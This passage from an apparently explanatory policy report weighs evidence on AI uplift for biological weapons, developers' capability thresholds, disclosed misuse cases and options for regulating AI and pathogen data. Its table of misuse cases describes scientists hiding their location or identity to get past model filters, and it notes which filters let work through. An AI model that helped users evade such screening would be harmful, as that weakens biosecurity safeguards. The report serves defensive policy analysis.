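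The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for beginners who used those models in that setting. Participants had it easier than an attacker would in some ways, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials, hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they also worked only four hours a day, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, limits an attacker would not face. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

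### Why the models did not help more

One explanation is that the beginners lacked tacit knowledge, which is hard to get from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

Another explanation is that the participants did not know how to use the models well. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model identify the fault. But participants who used AI more or uploaded more images did no better on the cell-growing task, so extra use alone would probably not have changed the results much.

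The models also gave bad advice. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because the right pieces were among the materials they requested. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

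This makes the practical work look easier. Twelve successes out of 56 is 21 per cent, whereas 12 out of 29 is 41 per cent. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That is probably an overestimate, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope much better with badly worded questions, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

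Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast the trial's result before it was known. The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast that 30 per cent would finish without AI and 40 per cent with it. The superforecasters expected 8 and 16 per cent. After seeing the result, participants predicted that 7 per cent of an AI group would finish in a repeat of the trial in 2026, rising to 11 per cent in 2030. Virologists thus seem to underestimate how hard their work is for a beginner, which is a reason to be cautious about expert opinion on uplift in general.

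Repeating the 2025 trial would be affordable. It cost $1.9 million, compared with about $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of written biology questions. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run one well. It recommends a new trial about every six months. Four new leading models came out while the 2025 trial was in progress. If a later trial finds a problem, companies can tighten the safeguards on a private model but not on published weights, so the developer of an open-weight model has more reason to wait for the result before releasing it.

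### What developers have concluded about their models

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could finish a trial of that size. They combine several kinds of test and compare the results with thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, includes expert red-teaming, two trials with human participants and several automated tests.

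Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could help people make known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns weapons that do not exist yet. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September as having reached CB-1. It has not judged any model to have crossed CB-2, but it called that decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

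OpenAI's scale is similar. A model counts as "High" if it could help people with basic technical training create known biological threats, and as "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI applied the High label first to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and then to GPT-5 the following month.

Whether a model meets a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's higher threshold used to describe a model that assists expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The 2026 version requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but in ordinary English, replacing a world-leading specialist is a much higher bar than assisting a team. The company's description of Mythos 5 comes close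 to the old wording.

The most informative test of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, was an exercise with skilled people (results quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In one scenario, 16 participants worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and 13 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to produce the same reports without it, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so by this estimate the model made the participants about seven times as fast.

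Despite the speed, the plans were still unworkable. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as mistaking a minor variation on existing work for something new. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably still below the higher threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have crossed it. That complaint is fair, because a company that sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result should at least state that score in advance. Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of exercise would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

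In an outside review of the decision on the previous version, Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the decision depended on tests that need a great deal of human work. The reviewers found that the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May 2026, before the release of Mythos 5. Tests with people are more realistic, but they are slow, rarely large, and hard for outsiders to repeat.

### What real users have asked for

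Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which customers used the company's models for research that could also support biological weapons. These cases show what people ask of a model outside a study, which tests cannot do. Anthropic believes that no AI developer had disclosed such cases before.

| Who was involved | Why Anthropic was concerned | What happened |
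|---|---|---|
| A platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military ties | A grant application to alter the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread or evade immunity better, at a military institute | Anthropic's filter blocked the requests. The company banned the accounts and told governments and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days |
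| A researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service | Weeks of planning for experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Filters kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help |
| A customer of another reseller, linked to a state-associated laboratory | A grant application about how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the project aimed to weaken the virus |
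| A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of venom toxins and software to design new ones, with medical aims but possible use as incapacitating agents | The filter let most of the work through. Anthropic later banned the account for hiding its location |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesign of several toxins, with progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague | The filter let most of the work through, and Anthropic banned the researcher's accounts |

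All five users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told The New York Times that the judgement was "incredibly nuanced", because nobody announces a plan to build a weapon. The same research could also lead to a vaccine. When the company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

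These records show that professional scientists with state backing want to use leading AI models for sensitive research and will conceal themselves to do so. They do not show how much the models helped, because there is no control group, or how common such use is, because Anthropic can find only the activity that its systems detect on its own service. That excludes everyone running open-weight models. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that none of the five was an obvious terrorist.

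### Why people read the evidence differently

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude from examples of model output that AI can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. On this view, the models have the knowledge, and the trial's poor results came from inexperienced users and outdated software. The reanalysis of the DNA task gives this view some support. So does a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI agents can carry out the first steps of using specialist biological software. If agents could do the remaining steps, users would need less expertise.

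People who are less worried point out that predictions of large uplift have already failed once. The beginners in the trial had free equipment, unfiltered models and no need to avoid the police, yet about 95 per cent of those with AI did not finish. METR takes the result to mean that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. Examples of good advice are also weak evidence of how often a user would get it or could tell it from bad advice.

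Both sides can be right if they are describing models from different dates. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which have improved most in the skills where the beginners fell short. A new trial of similar design could settle how large the change has been, but firsthand demonstrations by either side cannot.

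### Beginners, organised groups and states

A more basic complaint is that researchers have mostly studied the wrong people. Almost all the large trials involved beginners working alone, whereas the past programmes that came closest to mass harm had staff, money and some scientific training. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university biology training may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. All five of Anthropic's cases involved professionals.

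METR accepts that the 2025 trial directly tested only one kind of threat and wants studies of expert teams to begin now. These are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new, and the research itself could produce dangerous knowledge. Completion rates would also be a poor measure, since a good team might finish with or without AI. It would be more useful to measure how much time and money AI saves and how many specialists a team can do without. The Mythos 5.2 exercise measured time saved, but only over two days and without laboratory work.

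Focusing on beginners is still reasonable when the worry is that cheap AI will put biological weapons within reach of many more people, because most of those people will be beginners. Teams of experts matter far more when the worry is a new and more dangerous biological agent, and the published evidence about them is limited. An assessor should say which worry a study addresses before using it to support a rule.

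### How uplift and spread combine

The number of people who can use a capable model and the amount it helps each of them multiply together. A simple formula for the expected number of successful attacks is:

expected attacks a year = capable actors × yearly chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose 1,000 actors are capable of attempting a biological attack, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. These inputs are invented. They give 0.001 successful attacks a year, or one every thousand years on average. The table shows how this rate changes if AI increases the number of capable actors, their success rate or both.

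| Change | Actors | Chance of success | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% | 0.001 |
| Three times the success rate | 1,000 | 3% | 0.003 |
| Ten times the actors | 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| Both | 10,000 | 3% | 0.03 |

With both changes, the average gap between attacks falls from a thousand years to 33, and the chance of at least one attack in a decade rises from about 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. A threefold uplift is close to the largest consistent with the 2025 trial's results for a typical task, so a seemingly modest laboratory result could matter a great deal if access also spread widely.

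The last row probably overstates the effect, because it assumes the newcomers are as skilled as the original 1,000. If the original actors succeed 3 per cent of the time and the 9,000 newcomers only 0.2 per cent of the time, the total is 0.0048 attacks a year, less than a sixth of the figure in the table. The yearly chance of trying could also rise as people gained confidence, or fall if fewer newcomers had a serious plan.

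Nobody knows any of the three inputs. Trials can estimate how much AI multiplies the success rate on harmless tasks, but not the success rate of a real attack, which also depends on getting materials, staying secret and avoiding the police. Estimates of how many people have the necessary skill are informed guesses. The chance that a capable person tries is the most uncertain input. The worked example assumes it is 1 in 10,000. At 1 in a million, the last row of the table would fall to 0.0003 attacks a year, and at 1 in 1,000 it would rise to 0.3. The result varies a thousandfold across that range, while AI increases it thirtyfold in the worked example.

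Forecasters expected uplift to raise the overall risk less than proportionally. Parry and colleagues asked their panel for the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent after the panel learned the trial's result. The panel then considered a hypothetical trial in which 25 per cent of beginners completed the core tasks with AI and 5 per cent did so without it. The median forecast rose to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold uplift roughly doubled the initial estimate. One plausible reason is that much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents and from people who already have the skill, neither of which depends on what beginners can do.

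## Which AI systems biosecurity rules should cover

A government that wants to stop cheap AI from increasing the number of capable attackers must decide which AI systems to regulate. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) lists five kinds with biological uses: large language models, biological foundation models such as Evo 2, narrower design tools such as AlphaFold 3, agents that plan and carry out research, and autonomous laboratories. Nearly all their users are doing medicine or ordinary science, so a rule covering all five would burden thousands of harmless projects. Covering only the largest language models would miss tools that three students can build.

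### The case for targeted rules

The argument for acting early is that a legislature can repeal an unnecessary rule, but nobody can recall a contagious virus after its release or a model's weights after their publication. By itself, this argument would justify restricting almost any technology, because people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any of them. A rule that delays a medicine also causes deaths that repeal cannot reverse. The argument is more persuasive for a rule that affects very little research.

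Such a rule seems possible in biology. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues write that scientists can do almost all biological research at minimal risk to society. They want evaluators to test AI models first for abilities that could help someone create a contagious agent capable of causing a pandemic in people, or the equivalent in animals or plants. Toxins and non-contagious agents have lower priority because the harm they do is self-limiting. Pannu and colleagues recommend narrow restrictions instead of broad ones because attempts to restrict scientific information have always run into practical and legal trouble.

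A narrow rule can also be far cheaper. As an invented example, suppose that developers release 1,000 biological AI models a year, that ten are dangerous, and that a thorough test costs $200,000. Testing every model would cost $200 million. Reviewing each model's data and purpose for $2,000, then testing only the 50 models flagged by reviewers, would cost $12 million. But if those 50 included only nine of the ten dangerous models, one would go untested. Reviewers should therefore send doubtful cases for testing.

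One alternative to targeted rules is broad AI regulation, which addresses biological weapons along with cyberattacks, fraud, discrimination and other risks. A broad law can cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and duties such as protecting a model's weights reduce several risks at once. However, such a law needs a general test for which systems it covers, usually the size of the model or the company, so it may miss a small but dangerous biological model.

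The other alternative is to have no rules specific to AI. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and the leading AI companies have promised to test their models. But they can change those promises. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a model without equivalent ones. Academic developers face pressure to publish everything. When Google DeepMind restricted access to AlphaFold 3, scientists protested in an open letter, and within six months the company had released the code and weights. The Belfer Center cites an estimate that only about 3 per cent of biological models have any safeguards. Most of the rest are probably harmless, but a purely voluntary system doesn't require anyone to check.

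### Four ways to define what a rule covers

| Definition | What it catches | What it misses | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The largest general-purpose models, before release | Small biological models and cheaper copies of older models | A few rich companies |
| Tested capability | A dangerous model of any size | Models that nobody tests, and abilities that testers fail to bring out | Every developer who has to test, unless the state pays |
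| Type of training data | Small models that learn from sensitive data | General-purpose models that pick up the same knowledge from published papers | Virologists, vaccine developers and owners of data |
| Intended use | Products with a declared purpose, such as medical devices | Research models, and users who lie about their purpose | Makers of regulated products |

Regulators like training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to make a judgement about biology. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the Department of Commerce if a model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if its data were mainly biological sequences. The order did not stop anyone from releasing a model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

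The lower threshold could cover models that the general one would miss. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about nine trillion base pairs. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each base pair, so the total was about 6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion, or 2.2 × 10²⁴, operations. That is 22 times the biological threshold but about a forty-sixth of the general one.

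Even a threshold of 10²³ operations would miss many biological models. Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, mentions CodonBERT, a model for designing mRNA sequences that would cost about $1,000 to train on rented computers. If that sum buys 1,000 hours on a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, training takes 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly 300 times fewer than the threshold. Size is also a weak guide to ability in biology. Air Street Press, which is published by an investment firm, notes that the largest version of ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters, was only marginally better on some tasks than a predecessor with 650 million.

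The word "mainly" created another gap. If a developer had mixed biological sequences with a larger amount of ordinary text, the model would no longer have been trained mainly on biological data, and its threshold would have been a thousand times higher, even though it might have been just as good at biology.

### How a compute threshold erodes

A fixed threshold covers less as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the time for a capability's training compute to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

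t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln g

If software becomes three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²³ after ln 1,000 / ln 3, or about 6.3 years. It will fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ almost immediately, since a developer could reproduce it a year later with a third of the computing. Cheaper chips do not affect this calculation because the threshold is set in operations, not dollars. The table uses rates from the range of published estimates for software alone.

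| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 15.3 years |
| 2.1 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 3 years |

If cheaper chips cut the price of an operation 1.4-fold a year, a training run of 10²⁶ operations will cost about an eighth as much after 6.3 years, and many more companies will be able to afford one. The threshold would then cover more ordinary developers, but it would miss models that match the capability that first worried legislators and take fewer operations to train. It has already begun to miss such models. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 1/24 as many operations as the general threshold.

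Regulators could lower the threshold every year to follow a fixed capability. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁶ to about 4 × 10²³ after five years, and would then cover many harmless models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and lets officials raise it but not lower it, even though they must take gains in algorithmic efficiency into account. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another bill, under which only Congress could change the figure. A rising threshold makes sense for supervising the frontier, but not for biological risk, because expert laboratory advice remains just as dangerous after more capable models appear.

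### Capability, data and use

Testing a model's capabilities addresses the danger most directly. Pannu and colleagues would test what a model enables people to do, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, rather than rely on a list of forbidden organisms. Lists are easy to follow, but biologists now combine parts of different organisms, and a list cannot include an agent that does not exist yet.

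If a rule is based on capability, developers learn whether it applies to them only after they have trained and tested the model. Testing can also cost more than training. The 2025 laboratory trial with beginners cost about twice the estimated cost of training AlphaFold 2. A university group could not pay for anything similar, so such a rule needs a cheap first check and a public body to do the expensive testing. Legislators also have to define the capability precisely.

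Regulators can identify the type of training data before training begins, as they can with compute. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends considering both the amount and the kind of data, because a narrow biological model can become capable with much less computing than a language model. The most informative data show how a biological sequence affects what an organism does, and Pannu and colleagues say a shortage of such data still limits these models. A definition based on data could therefore cover a $1,000 model that every compute threshold misses. But models can sometimes infer what a developer has left out from related material, as the Belfer Center warns. The rule would also mainly burden people who study dangerous pathogens to make vaccines and drugs, which could weaken the defence it is meant to protect.

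Defining which AI systems biosecurity rules cover by their intended use fails to address misuse, because attackers conceal their purpose and a published model has no fixed purpose. The definition works well for ordinary product safety. A hospital needs to know that diagnostic software is accurate, for example, and the manufacturer has every reason to state what the software is for. Applied to misuse, the definition can put the regulatory burden on the wrong systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, biological AI inside a medical device may count as "high-risk", while a stand-alone research model with more potential for misuse may not.

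The best design probably uses several definitions at different stages. Developers would have to get a model checked for dangerous abilities if they trained it with compute above a threshold, or on sensitive biological data, however little compute they used. The result would determine any further duties, so a large model with no dangerous abilities would need only the check.

### What binds developers now

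The EU's AI Act is the most comprehensive law in force. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document those models and give instructions to companies that build on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties.

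In October 2026 GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identified three weaknesses in this system. Companies use different methods and baselines to test for biological risk, so regulators struggle to compare the results. Companies also mostly test the public version of a model and focus less on versions for trusted users, which may carry different biological risks. Finally, regulators have little information about how companies monitor and respond to new problems. GovAI makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold. Naming the response in advance would make it harder for a company to reinterpret a bad result.

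The AI Act has no separate rules for biological models. Some might count as general-purpose if regulators read the definition broadly, but models used only for scientific research are exempt. Evo 2 would in any case be below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for presuming systemic risk. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, not yet law, that would partly fill this gap. An advisory group would monitor biological models throughout their life and could raise an alert about "biological systemic risk", which officials could then pursue under the AI Act.

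California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts expert-level help with a biological weapon as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak would have exceeded the casualty threshold, unlike the 2001 anthrax letters.

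New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed covered developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, which is sensible because compute thresholds are eroding. The governor negotiated amendments that bring the law closer to California's, so developers need to check the amended version. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

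Congress had passed no safety requirements for AI models when the Belfer Center surveyed the law in August 2026. A June executive order lets developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary and covers only cybersecurity. The White House's March proposal for national AI legislation contained no safeguards against biological risks.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed bill. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks. A company with over $50 million in revenue that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would also need a safety plan and yearly audits. The largest companies would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are adequate.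 If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers in the same areas. Replacing the California and New York laws with a stronger national standard could improve biosecurity, but a weak standard could remove some of the few binding duties that exist. Two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its override of state laws would make it harmful on balance. The FRONTIER Act's override concerns frontier AI, so states might still be able to write rules for small biological models.

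LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

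| Law or bill | Small developers | Academic biological models | Open-weight models from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Basic duties for general-purpose models, and full duties only for systemic risk | Mostly outside | Covered if the developer offers the model in the EU |
| California | Outside the main duties | Outside | Possibly covered if a large developer has enough ties to the state |
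| New York | Mostly outside | Outside | Possibly covered above the size thresholds |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A public report, if the model is above 10²⁶ operations | Outside, because the bill covers only models built for general use | Covered above 10²⁶ operations if the developer does business with the United States |

A university team that built a dangerous but narrow biological model would therefore have almost no binding duties under any of these measures. The rules can be enforced against foreign companies only if they have customers or property that a court can act against. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, does business in both Europe and America, but its structure-prediction model Protenix is too specialised for most of these rules to cover. Even if they did cover it, a fine would do little about open weights that people had already downloaded.

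### Whether AI is the wrong layer to regulate

Ball thinks the difficulty of drawing these lines is a sign that governments are regulating the wrong thing. Ball's early 2024 essay describes software as a form of knowledge, which spreads whatever governments do. Rules for the frontier soon become outdated because small developers catch up. Someone planning a massacre will not worry about complying with a federal standard. To keep such a person from using AI, a government would have to remove open models, open datasets and common programming tools from the internet, which Ball says would take something like China's Great Firewall.

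Making a weapon also takes equipment and materials. Ball would regulate those instead, through mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders, export controls on synthesis machines, and identity checks on the customers of data centres and remotely operated laboratories. Ball accepts standards for AI in particular products, such as medical devices, because agencies already have ways to enforce them.

Ball is right about models that are already public and models as cheap to train as CodonBERT. No law can make people delete their copies, and a government that tried to license every $1,000 training run would have to monitor an enormous amount of ordinary research. These are good reasons to reject any rule that depends on controlling all capable AI.

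But a rule can work without the attacker's cooperation. Aum Shinrikyo would never have registered a model with a regulator, yet it could not have used a model that its developer had tested, found dangerous and kept private. The duty to test models and withhold dangerous ones falls on developers, most of whom are companies and universities that obey the law. It applies before publication, while access to the model can still be controlled, and a government can examine a few dozen new models a year without a national firewall.

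Controls on equipment have gaps too. The Belfer Center notes that desktop synthesis machines let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a company that might screen the order. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) adds that AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening and that no single measure closes all the gaps. Even Ball's list includes identity checks at data centres, which are partly a control on AI.

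The evidence has also changed since 2024. Ball relied on RAND's finding that language models did not significantly improve attack plans, but models have improved greatly since that exercise. Ball also argued that anyone with the skill and equipment to build a novel weapon would hardly need AI. That argument does not cover groups that have money and premises but too little skill. Ball's objection is therefore a strong argument for prioritising physical controls, but it does not show that narrow rules for new models are useless.

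### Watching for new datasets first

A 2025 report from the US National Academies, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, recommends watching for warning signs before restricting models. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) reproduces the recommendation. The Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, would monitor the data that dangerous models would need:

- If researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease, then officials should test whether AI models can predict or design that severity.
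- If good datasets connect the genetic history of viruses with how outbreaks spread, then officials should look for models of transmissibility.
- If a model can reliably generate a new virus that copies itself, then officials should assess the risk of its use in a weapon.

This approach takes advantage of the scarcity of experimental data. Officials can anticipate a large new dataset because producing one requires funding and years of laboratory work, and they don't have to predict which algorithm will matter. Most researchers would be unaffected. The approach also works for small biological models, most of which fall below compute thresholds.

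The weak point is the delay between the two steps. Three students built Boltz-1 in four months, so a team could train a model on a new public dataset before an agency had designed a test for it. By then, nobody could withdraw the dataset. The review would work better if it began when a funder approved the project, while the owners could still decide who should have access. Officials would also miss private datasets unless companies had to declare them, and might miss a general-purpose model that had learned the same information from thousands of papers.

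The recommendation also gives much more detail about when to look for new risks than about how to respond to them. The National Academies judged that designing new self-replicating pathogens was far beyond the AI models of the time. Scientists have since used AI to produce novel viruses, although the best-known ones infect only bacteria. Such a warning is useful only if somebody has already decided how to respond. Legislators could agree in advance that a particular test result would trigger a temporary limit on publishing a model's weights, and that the limit would expire unless a regulator presented evidence for renewing it.

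### A test for a well-aimed rule

Someone drafting or judging a rule can check it against these conditions:

1. **It names the harm.** "Help in creating an agent that could cause a pandemic" gives testers something to measure, while "biological risk" would take in much of medicine.
2. **It can reach a small dangerous model and release a large harmless one.** Compute alone does neither, though it can help decide which models to check first.
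3. **Officials can adjust it in both directions.** The FRONTIER Act fails this condition because its threshold can only rise.
4. **It applies before publication.** For an open-weight model, a duty that begins afterwards comes too late.
5. **The people who must comply can afford to.** If a test costs more than the model did, the state should pay for it or provide it.
6. **A bad result has a stated consequence.** The 2023 order produced reports but did not say what would happen if one was alarming.
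7. **It is still worth having if attackers and some foreign developers ignore it.** The drafter should be able to say which models it would keep out of an attacker's hands, and for how long.

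## Where to place the controls

An attacker who uses AI still has to turn information into a physical agent. Along the way, governments or companies can put controls on biological data, models trained on that data, services that answer questions, companies that make DNA, and laboratories. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, separates technical safeguards from societal ones. Developers build technical safeguards into a model or the service around it, while societal safeguards include supply-chain security and other measures in the physical world.

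Most technical safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads a model or trains their own avoids these safeguards, but still needs materials and a place to work to make a weapon. Downloading and training call for different controls, because restricting a dataset can stop a group from training a new model but doesn't affect a published model that has already learned from the data.

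| Control | Who must act | If the attacker downloads a model | If the attacker trains a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted datasets | Funders, data owners, regulators | Fails if the model has already learned from the data | Holds unless the data are public or stolen |
| Filtered training data | Model developers | Weakens, because users can retrain the model | Fails |
| Testing before release | Developers and public testers | Holds if developers withhold the models that fail | Fails |
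| Refusals and classifiers | Companies that host models | Fails | Fails |
| Managed access | Developers | Holds for models that nobody has published or stolen | Fails |
| Synthesis screening | DNA suppliers, makers of synthesis machines, governments | Holds, though AI design can weaken it | The same |
| Laboratory oversight | Laboratory operators, governments | Holds unless the attacker has a laboratory | The same |

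### Restricted datasets

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for controlling data. It sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from the data. The name is modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated. A companion article, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), argues for the plan in *Science*.

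| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Data linking viruses that could cause animal pandemics to traits such as the range of species they infect | Accredited users |
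| BDL-3 | Data linking viruses likely to infect people to traits such as transmissibility and severity | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening of users in advance, with the closest monitoring |

At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to analyse patient records. None has yet handled a large AI training run, which would need far more computing power. The operator would also have to stop users from taking the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

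There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of the protein model ESM3 left out viral proteins, and its scores on virus-related tests fell noticeably. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model did poorly at predicting the fitness of human viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the experimental measurements that the upper levels of their scheme protect. If models can infer dangerous traits from ordinary sequences, the levels will need to be redrawn.

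Their rules would cover only newly created data, because trying to withdraw public archives would be hopeless. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), high-risk data cannot be recalled once it is on the open web. The plan is therefore much more useful at its upper levels than at BDL-1. Attackers can already download many viral genomes, but a large new set of measurements of what makes a virus spread would be expensive for them to reproduce.

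Restrictions on data could also delay the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines this possibility in the first weeks of the pandemic. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine designers started work within days. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That works once officials recognise the outbreak, but access to the data may be most useful before then. The exemption would be safer if it began automatically when a laboratory reported an unfamiliar human infection, with officials able to reverse it later.

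In ordinary years, the main drawback of controls is delay. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines, a neutral appeal body and rules specific enough that two committees would classify the same dataset alike. They also want Congress to pay for a shared secure platform, because small laboratories could not afford their own.

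An independent Pathogen Data Board would write rules that bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues oppose putting the NIH in charge permanently because it also funds much of the research. A national board cannot stop a foreign laboratory from publishing equivalent data, so the plan depends on other countries with large biology programmes adopting similar rules. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's August 2026 report, told Axios that governments could fund large new "biodata factories" and still reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists.

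### Filtering and testing before release

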